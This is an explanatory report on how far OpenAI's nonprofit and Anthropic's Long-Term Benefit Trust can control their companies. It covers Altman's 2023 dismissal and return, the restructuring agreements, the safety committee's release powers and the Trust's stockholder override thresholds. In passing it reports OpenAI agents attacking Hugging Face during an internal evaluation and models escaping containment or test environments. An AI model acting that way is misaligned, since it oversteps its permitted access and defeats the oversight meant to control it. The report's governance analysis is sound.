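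The directors agreed on Tuesday, November 21, to rehire Altman. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Musk's lawyer, Molo, questioned Altman about his terms for returning. They included replacing the old board and choosing new directors with Nadella's approval, according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). D'Angelo kept his seat, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined the board. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024, after an outside review of the dismissal.

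### The WilmerHale review

On December 8, 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the review. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report.

According to the summary, the old board had accurately described its decision and reasons. It had dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. They had acted quickly, without warning important partners, investigating fully, or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion"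 but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

That last finding leaves open whether dismissing Altman was a reasonable choice, since a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if the person's conduct doesn't require it. The special committee nevertheless recommended that the board endorse Altman's rehiring, and the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. The board also elected three more directors and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers.

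The people who commissioned the review owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, which is a reason for caution. But Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers.

### Could the board have held out?

One explanation for Altman's return is that the directors had almost no bargaining power. An AI company depends on skilled staff, computing power and money. OpenAI's staff were ready to leave, and Microsoft had the computing power and money. The agreements that put the mission first protected the directors from investors who might object to losing money, but did not oblige employees to stay. California law voids most agreements not to join a competitor, and OpenAI's exit agreements restricted what former employees could say about the company but not where they could work.

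In theory, directors who put OpenAI's mission above the company could have accepted the company's collapse. Sutskever described a meeting where executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but thought the answer that week was "definitely 'No'".

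Toner's answer fit the written rules, but Microsoft's offer made it much harder to act on. If the employees had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have continued much the same research under Altman, and the nonprofit would have had no power over them. The threat of mass resignation therefore put pressure even on directors who cared nothing for the company's value.

Later testimony supports this explanation. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever told the court he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Courthouse News reported that Nadella had worried that employees would leave en masse. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, Murati said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly.

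All three had helped or supported Altman's return, so they had some reason to say that OpenAI would have been ruined without it. Nobody tested the employees' threat to leave, either. They risked little by signing a letter, but could have missed the share sale if they had left. Some might have stayed if the directors had held out for another week, but the directors couldn't know how many, and waiting would have put the whole company at risk.

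### Preparation and silence

Another explanation is that the board had enough power but used it badly. The best evidence is Sutskever's deposition. He called the process "rushed" and said the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He had written a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He had not checked her accounts with the others involved, including Brad Lightcap, Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon. He explained, "It didn't occur to me". He still thought secondhand knowledge could be useful, but only as "an invitation for further investigation".

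He also had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal, but by Saturday it was clear that they did.

Before the dismissal, Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that Altman, if he learned of the directors' discussions, would "find a way to make them disappear". He sent it to the outside directors in a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. Directors who have to hide an inquiry from the chief executive can't easily interview senior staff or ask their largest partner for support. The board was therefore poorly prepared partly because it had little practical control to begin with.

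Fear of Altman's interference cannot explain why the directors stayed silent after Friday. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them about their reasons, and called the episode "amateur city". The directors could have given examples. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Legal risk may have kept the directors quiet, but employees deciding whether to sign the letter heard a general charge of dishonesty from the board while their leaders publicly supported Altman.

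Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision to dismiss Altman, but that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team so. Murati had not wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati's own support would have done that. She said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own choice would decide it.

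A better-prepared board would have secured Murati's public support, or chosen another interim chief executive, before the announcement. It would also have spoken to Microsoft and prepared an explanation for the staff. Those steps might have kept enough employees at OpenAI for the decision to stand, but it would still have needed their consent.

### Was the dismissal a mistake?

Altman's defenders can give the simpler explanation that the directors were wrong about him and the company corrected their error. Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and regretted the "misunderstandings". Nadella suggested that jealousy or miscommunication might have caused the dispute.

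The trial also produced sworn evidence against Altman. Murati testified that he told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review by OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026). Asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". She also testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

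The dispute over the safety review concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI announced in November 2023. Sutskever had included the dispute in his memo, but he admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. David Schizer, a law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, was asked to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and falsely told others that none was required. He said a nonprofit's board cannot accept such conduct, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), but his opinion applies to Altman only if the assumption is true.

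Murati's testimony makes the complaint about Altman's candor harder to explain away as a misunderstanding, but it does not settle whether dismissing him was the right response. She called her own concerns "completely management related" and wanted Altman back. Toner had a personal stake in the conflict. She told an interviewer, Fortune (2024) reported, that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish that paper and had at one point supported asking her to leave. The verdict in Musk's lawsuit did not resolve the matter either, because it depended on when Musk had sued.

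Even if the dismissal was a mistake, that doesn't explain well why Altman returned. The employees who signed the letter attacked "the process" of the dismissal, and most of them had never seen the memo. The directors rehired Altman 17 days before the new board hired WilmerHale to investigate, so the people who reversed the decision had not first examined whether it was correct.

The employees' ability to leave best explains Altman's return. The board's mistakes probably made the reversal faster and more complete, and they may have been decisive if a better explanation of the dismissal could have divided the staff. But those mistakes did so much damage mainly because the employees could work elsewhere.

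### Legal control and effective control

OpenAI's board had legal control, meaning that courts would recognize its decisions as valid. By Monday, however, it had lost effective control, because the people needed to carry out its decisions would no longer do so.

In a 2024 podcast that Molo played in court, Altman said that although the board had "the legal ability to fire me, in practice it didn't ...". He called that "its own kind of governance failure". When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he pointed out that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Both descriptions are accurate. The directors reversed the dismissal themselves, so nobody had to break, amend or reinterpret the rule that let them dismiss the chief executive. An executive who expects a board to back down has less reason to fear dismissal, even if the rules allow it.

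The consumer group Public Citizen later asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit company now effectively controlled the nonprofit. But the nonprofit's legal rights still mattered to investors. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that a later funding deal required OpenAI to repay investors if it did not change its structure within two years. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on its fundraising, told Transformer that removing the charity's control would significantly raise OpenAI's value to investors. OpenAI has since changed its structure.

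The episode is weaker evidence about safety frameworks. OpenAI did not publish its first Preparedness Framework until December 2023, the month after the dismissal, and the directors did not accuse Altman of breaking any specific written safety rule. The nearest thing to one in the dispute was the internal review that GPT-4 Turbo may have skipped, which the directors did not mention in either of their public statements. They asked employees to trust their judgment about private conversations. If they had instead delayed a model because it had crossed a published capability threshold, employees could have compared the test results with the rule, and would have had to accept only a delay rather than the loss of their chief executive. Some might still have threatened to leave, especially if a rival was about to release a similar model.

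## Can OpenAI's nonprofit stop the company today?

Since October 2025, written agreements with two states have guaranteed a board committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, the power to hold back an individual model. OpenAI's directors therefore no longer have to dismiss the chief executive, as they tried to in 2023, to stop something they think is dangerous.

OpenAI had planned to give up much more. In December 2024 it proposed a company that would run itself, alongside a separate charity for causes such as health care and education. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) confirmed that the nonprofit would instead stay in control and become a significant shareholder. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to pressure from Bonta and Delaware's attorney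 general, Kathy Jennings. Each attorney general then set conditions for not opposing the new structure. Bonta set out his in a memorandum dated October 27, 2025, and Jennings issued a similar statement the next day. These two documents are the restructuring agreements.

### Control through the Class N shares

The Foundation controls OpenAI's public benefit corporation through a special class of stock, Class N. Under the memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025), these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, points out that the company's certificate of incorporation also lets other stockholders remove directors.

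| Decision | Who can make it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a company director | The Foundation's board | Its duty to the mission |
| Remove a company director | The Foundation's board, or two-thirds of the stockholders' votes | Stockholders can remove at most a third of the board in twelve months |
| Change the company's mission or sell the business | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | The attorney general gets 21 days' notice of a new mission or a change of control |
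| Give up the Class N shares | The Foundation's board | Probably the same notice, as a change of control |
| End the California memorandum | OpenAI and the attorney general together | Both must consent in writing |

Stockholders could remove a director who kept blocking profitable releases, but the Foundation would choose the replacement. Removal would not be easy, because the Foundation held 26% of the common stock when the restructuring closed. If every share carries one vote, the other stockholders would have needed about 90% of their own votes to reach two-thirds without the Foundation's support.

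OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before any material cut in the rights of the Class N shares. Bonta's office can hire experts during that time at the Foundation's expense, and the notice doesn't count as filed until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts. The memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, but he could use the time to ask a court for a temporary order blocking the change.

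### What the safety committee can do

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. OpenAI (2024) described it then as making recommendations to the full board, with Altman as a member. The restructuring agreements guarantee it much more power, with an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Executives therefore can't overrule the committee by showing that they followed the Preparedness Framework.

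The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings as an observer. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since before the restructuring took effect.

On safety and security issues, the committee and the company's directors must consider only the mission. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may weigh what a two-month delay would cost stockholders against the public benefit, but at OpenAI that loss is not supposed to count. A director could still argue that revenue serves the mission because it pays for safety research, and a judge might find it hard to tell when that argument was an excuse.

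The memorandum gives the committee oversight of model development and deployment, but the strongest measure it names is halting a release. It doesn't say whether the committee could stop a training run or an internal test. Models can do harm before release. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal evaluation.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Microsoft kept a 27% stake and has access to OpenAI's models through 2032. The committee oversees OpenAI and the affiliates it controls, which don't include Microsoft. The memorandum doesn't cover what would happen if the committee halted a model that Microsoft could already use.

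### What the attorneys general can do about a breach

The memorandum sends disputes to the state court in San Francisco. It sets no fines, so the obvious remedy is a court order requiring OpenAI to do what it promised, such as restoring an authority it had taken from the committee.

The attorneys general can also use charity law against the Foundation's directors. Not For Private Gain argues that they could act if those directors fail to remove company directors who undermine the mission, or if a safety committee releases a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". A state would still have to prove the directors' motive, or show that no loyal and careful director could have made the same decision.

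Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, and he reserved all other rights. If OpenAI concealed something important, he could argue that the agreement no longer held. Undoing the restructuring would be much harder than blocking it would have been, because OpenAI has since raised another $122 billion from investors.

Officials depend heavily on OpenAI for information. Senior executives must be available to meet California Attorney General Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year, but nobody has published what they discuss. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta presented the recapitalization as ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". The state has since sued over OpenAI's safety practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint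 for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, names both the company and the Foundation as defendants.

### The promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter describes a more drastic way for the company to stop. OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. AGI means roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's leaders made this promise in 2018 because they feared a race late in AGI development that would leave no time for safety precautions.

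A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the California memorandum only obliges the company to publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Delaware's summary goes a little further, stating that the company will use them. Not For Private Gain concluded that the promise to stop and assist would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. The attorneys general could still cite the promise as evidence of what the mission requires.

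The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It suggests a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but doesn't say who would estimate that chance, who would judge a rival's values, or what assistance would involve. These questions have become more pressing. In August 2026 Altman predicted that OpenAI would be running something he considered AGI internally before 2027. Anyone who shares that expectation may well think Anthropic or Google is close too.

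OpenAI has good commercial reasons to leave the trigger vague. If it were precise, investors would know when the company would stop competing, and rivals and regulators could check whether it had reached that point. The promise also requires a willing partner, and the 2023 merger talks with Anthropic ended without a deal.

The company's directors would also have to decide whether helping a rival is a safety issue or a matter of business strategy. They may consider only the mission on safety issues, but on business strategy they must balance it against stockholders' returns, which would make stopping much harder to justify. In its policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by "five core principles", a separate list from the Charter's four.

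### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the Foundation can hold the company back comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. On May 12, 2026, Kolter testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's questions or requests for more data before a final review had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that the committee had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony, calls it encouraging, and lists OpenAI as compliant on the committee's power to halt releases.

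A delay suggests that the company had meant to release the model sooner, as we would expect if a rule had changed its decision. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compared the big AI companies and concluded that they resolve any tension in favor of financial interest, whatever their legal structure. A delay also counts against that conclusion.

But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. Executives may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because waiting a few days for missing test results did them little harm. Kolter was under oath, but he was also describing his own committee's work at a trial about whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. His account is good evidence that the committee has this power and uses it, but it doesn't show whether executives would accept a delay of several months while a rival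 launched a similar model.

The committee's part in the events of summer 2026 is less clear. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, which OpenAI launched in early September. OpenAI had classified Astra as having critical cyber capabilities, so the committee presumably decided the safeguards were good enough. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier failures to contain its agents. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

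### Who watches the company?

Until September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Kolter was the only exception, so every other member of the safety committee was also a director of the company the committee was supposed to oversee. If the Foundation's board had wanted to replace the company's board, those nine would have been voting on their own seats.

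OpenAI claims to have "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today", Transformer reports. Overlapping boards have an advantage, because directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is doing. Toner says the 2023 board did not always know. The agreements also require both boards to put the mission first on safety, so a director who serves on both doesn't face conflicting rules when reviewing a model.

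The conflict comes more from the directors' habits and interests. The same people approve the company's budgets and revenue plans, and must then disregard them when deciding whether to hold back a product. The agreements require directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties. The company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a large OpenAI customer. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, whose banks also buy from OpenAI, joined in July. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but its board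 decides who qualifies. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, wants an independent charity to control the nonprofit's assets instead, according to the Economic Security Project.

The Foundation has its own financial reason to hurry. It holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the safety committee toward early releases.

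### Staff and secret terms

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for them full time. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and by September it still had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", although the Foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety.

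The Foundation could get staff if its directors wanted them, so if the committee still has none of its own, the directors have not insisted on it. The memorandum obliges the company to lend the Foundation employees and give it access to models and research, free of charge, when it reasonably needs them for the mission. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation is also wealthy. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) cites a New York Times report that it is the largest American charity, though much of its wealth is OpenAI stock.

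OpenAI has not published several of the most important terms, including the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority and the contract that gives the committee its approval right over the company. It also hasn't explained what it counts as a "safety and security" issue. Bonta's office was entitled to a copy of the contract and must receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, so executives can't quietly amend these terms.

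Reinterpreting the rules would be easier. If the company signed a contract to supply a military customer, or resumed testing a model that had just escaped its test environment, executives could classify the decision as ordinary business. The committee might then never see it, and nobody outside the company could compare that classification with the contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the relevant wording.

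### After the first year

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The California text says that a "current" director would take this role, and a strict reading might exclude a newcomer, but Delaware asked only for two directors who are not on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, accepts that OpenAI met the requirement but calls the appointment the "bare minimum" and suggests it may have been a public relations move.

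OpenAI would be unlikely to choose Christiano if it wanted a quiet committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and asked the world to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He brings expertise to the committee and is its second member without a seat on the company's board. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board too, and he also advises a US government AI center, where he has recused himself from matters involving OpenAI.

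The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain had found no such report by September 2026 and expected the first soon, since the restructuring closed in October 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. The memorandum gives no calendar date, so OpenAI might say it has until the end of the year, but the report is overdue if the first year ran from the closing.

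### What a stock listing would change

*42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. Its finance chief told employees in August to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Altman later ruled out 2026, citing concerns about AI safety.

Selling shares to the public would not by itself cancel the Class N shares or the committee's contract. The company would need the Foundation's approval to weaken the Class N rights, and the attorneys general would get notice. Not For Private Gain still calls on OpenAI to confirm that all these powers would survive a public offering, because investment banks and large investors may ask for changes before they buy.

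New shares would also dilute the Foundation's ordinary stock. Not For Private Gain estimates that fundraising in March 2026 may already have reduced the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 22%. At that level, the other stockholders would need about 86% of their own votes to remove a director, and if the stake fell to 15%, they would need about 78%. Even then, they could remove only a third of the board each year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

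The share price may put more pressure on directors than those votes do. If the committee halted a major release at a listed company, the stock could fall within minutes, and employees paid partly in shares would see how much they had lost. Employees also had a share sale at stake when they threatened to leave in 2023. But a company that sells shares to the public has to file its certificate of incorporation and its material contracts, so a listing might let outsiders read the contract that gives the safety committee its power.

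## Can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust overrule managers or investors?

Unlike the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, Anthropic's Trust can't hold back a model. It chooses most of the directors who oversee the executives, so its influence over a release depends on how those directors vote. Its power over investors depends on who can rewrite its terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 appears to have changed who can do this.

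### How the Trust works

Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue a trustee who neglects them. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a goal and has no beneficiaries. Delaware law permits this form. The law professor John Morley and two lawyers who helped design the Trust describe its terms (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The trustees must use their powers to make sure that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. A trustee who cared only about safety, or only about profit, would therefore depart from the Trust's purpose.

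Because the trust has no beneficiaries to enforce its agreement, the agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The company and its investors would have little reason to complain if the trustees approved whatever directors management wanted. But if the trustees insisted on caution that cost the company money, investors could go to court and argue that the trustees had neglected the part of their purpose that concerns profit.

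The Trust holds Class T stock, which has no financial value but lets it elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic phased in this right according to dates and fundraising milestones, starting with one director out of five, and promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. Accounts of the schedule differ, but the certificate of incorporation set the dates. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that, under the certificate as it stood in 2024, the Trust could elect a second director from July of that year and a third from November. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), a new certificate gave the Trust four of seven seats in February 2026.

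Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have appointed their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Before appointing anyone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The chief executive can therefore comment on prospective trustees, who would help choose most of the board that could dismiss him, but the duty to consult doesn't give him a veto.

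### Electing directors and directing the company

Anthropic's share-sale filing states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). In 2023, Anthropic said it expected the Trust to deal mainly with extreme events and long-range issues, such as making sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than put being first to market above everything else.

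If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they would first need information about it. Their agreement with the company lets them request whatever information and resources they reasonably need, though the company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The certificate also requires Anthropic to warn the Trust before certain major actions. loops lists two examples, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The 2024 certificate required five days' warning before a transfer of half the voting power.

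The trustees could then share their concerns with the directors they had elected. Those directors have their own legal duties and don't take orders from the Trust. If the directors disagreed, the trustees could remove them and elect others, who could vote to delay the model or dismiss the chief executive. This might take weeks, while executives can release a finished model in a day. The Trust's power is therefore better suited to a long disagreement about how the company is run than to an emergency. The power to remove directors may also have an effect without being used, since directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to listen to the trustees.

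If the Trust's four directors vote together on the seven-member board, they win four to three. If one of their seats is empty, the vote can tie at three to three. Under the certificate that loops read in October 2026, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. One vacancy could therefore let him decide a dispute between the Trust's directors and the rest of the board.

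Zinner reports that, under the final prospectus for the share sale, one of the Trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement. If the trustees couldn't get that approval, they would have only three of the seven directors, which isn't a majority.

### Three ways to change the Trust

The Trust also has to be able to keep its powers if others try to take them away. According to Morley and his co-authors, the same procedures apply to important amendments to the trust agreement, the certificate and the main contracts between the Trust and the company.

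| Who must agree | When they can use this route |
|---|---|
| The trustees and the stockholders | At any time |
| The trustees and the company's directors | Only before the trustees can elect a majority of the board |
| A supermajority of the stockholders, without the trustees | At any time, but the required supermajority grows |

The time limit on the second route makes sense because, once the trustees could elect most of the directors, it stopped them and their appointees from rewriting the arrangement without asking any stockholder. Under the schedule in the 2024 certificate, this route closed in November 2024.

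Only the third route could let investors overrule the Trust. AI Lab Watch found that the 2024 certificate gave stockholders two ways to reach the supermajority. They could hold a single vote of all the voting stock, or separate votes of three groups, all of which had to approve. Two of those groups held preferred stock, the kind that investors usually buy in a private company. The Series A investors had bought theirs in an early funding round.

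| Vote | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single vote of all voting stock | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | A majority | At least 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock | A majority | At least 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | A majority | At least 75% |

The single vote excluded the Trust's own stock, and both methods excluded non-voting preferred stock. Amending the parts of the certificate that protect the Trust also required approval from at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so once the Trust had elected three, at least two of them would have had to agree. AI Lab Watch thought this gave the Trust strong protection against changes to the certificate, but perhaps not against changes to the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

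Anthropic has since replaced that certificate. When loops read the version in force in October 2026, it had no clause letting other stockholders override the Trust. loops concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. A separate voting agreement, to which the Trust appears to be a party, was also unpublished, and loops thought it might require the Trust to choose directors in certain ways.

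### How many votes can stop an override?

A hypothetical company with 1,000 shares shows how the 2024 thresholds worked. Its founders hold 150 shares, investment funds hold 550, and two technology companies hold 300 non-voting shares, so only 700 count.

| Single vote of all voting stock | If all 1,000 shares had votes | With the 300 non-voting shares left out |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed at 75% | 750 | 525 |
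| Smallest block that can prevent an override | 251 | 176 |
| Votes needed at 85% | 850 | 595 |
| Smallest block that can prevent an override | 151 | 106 |

At the 75% threshold, the funds can override the Trust alone, because their 550 votes exceed the 525 required. At 85% they need 595, so the founders can stop them. If the technology companies could vote too, they and the funds would together have exactly the 850 votes needed at 85%, and the founders couldn't stop them. In this example, excluding the technology companies' votes protects the Trust if the founders want to protect it.

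Excluding non-voting shares from the count also lowers the number needed for an override. With an 85% threshold, holders of 595 shares, or less than 60% of the company, can change the Trust's terms. Non-voting stock therefore helps the Trust only if its owners would have voted for the change; otherwise it makes an override easier.

The separate votes make blocking harder for an outside investor. Suppose the funds' 550 shares consist of 100 Series A shares and 450 later preferred shares. After November 2025, the founders can override the Trust with 113 of their own 150 votes, 50 Series A votes and 338 of the later investors' votes. That is 501 votes, or about 72% of the total, compared with the 85% required in a single vote. A fund with 110 later preferred shares could defeat the single vote but would be three shares short of blocking the later investors' separate vote. The founders could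 block both methods, so an override with less than 85% of the votes needs the support of most of the founders' shares.

### Is the Trust powerless?

Zach Stein-Perlman warned about these thresholds on his blog, AI Lab Watch, before anyone outside Anthropic had publicly analyzed them. Anthropic had disclosed only that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch argued that this was consistent with the Trust losing its powers as soon as it did anything stockholders disliked. A few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might control enough shares to override the trustees. They might not need to vote, because trustees who feared an override might avoid provoking one.

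Anthropic could easily have published a percentage, so Stein-Perlman suspected that the details it kept secret were weak and would embarrass the company. He accepted that other groups might need a way to intervene if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate, but he thought the public should be able to see how they could do so.

The designers had a serious reason to include an override. Without one, nobody else could replace trustees who became careless or fell out with one another, because the trustees choose their own successors, have no owners above them and can stay indefinitely. The company would be stuck with a board mostly chosen by them. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said that it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try". It raised the required supermajorities over time because it expected to need fewer corrections and to have more at stake.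 Investors might also have refused to invest in a company whose controlling body they could never change.

The certificate addressed some of Stein-Perlman's objections. An 85% threshold is high, and non-voting preferred shares didn't count toward it, so an investor could own a large part of Anthropic without having any power over the Trust. Stein-Perlman later tentatively concluded that the thresholds were reasonable. He also became less worried about stockholders' right to enforce the trust agreement after someone told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules.

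His objection to the secrecy was harder to answer. A strict threshold in the certificate does little if the trust agreement contains an easier way to remove the trustees, and outsiders couldn't check whether it did. The designers' reasons for having an override don't explain why its terms had to be private.

Some people who replied to Stein-Perlman asked whether boards and similar bodies usually fail by design or in practice. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, focuses on design but also raises the practical problem. Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI's experience made it dangerous to assume that real power in an AI company matches "what's on paper". Anthropic's Trust could have an unbreakable right to elect directors and still achieve little if the trustees chose directors who always agreed with management.

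### What the Trust has done

The Trust was slow to use its powers. It was supposed to elect its first director in the fall of 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce the appointment of Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, until May 2024. Two of the original trustees had left by then, and their seats stayed empty for a time. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, left in April 2024.

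The certificate's schedule allowed the Trust to elect a majority of the board from November 2024. Its appointees did not make up a majority until April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined Kreps, Reed Hastings of Netflix and Chris Liddell as the fourth Trust appointee among seven directors. During the delay of about 17 months, Anthropic's board had less independence from its founders and investors than its own rules allowed. The delay doesn't prove that the trustees were weak, since they may have wanted to choose carefully.

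The directors elected by the Trust did not keep their majority for long. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. During those months the board had three directors whom the Trust had elected and three whom it had not, and Amodei held the tie-breaking vote. The empty seat was enough to end the majority, without anyone amending a rule or defying the trustees.

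The trustees have also changed. By October 2026, the only one left from the original five was Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others, according to Lichtenberg, were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. The fifth seat was still vacant when Anthropic issued its final prospectus.

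These are experienced people with reputations to protect, but unlike Christiano, none of them is known mainly for AI safety research. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees without that background can still ask good questions about a model, but they depend more on others to judge whether the answers are right.

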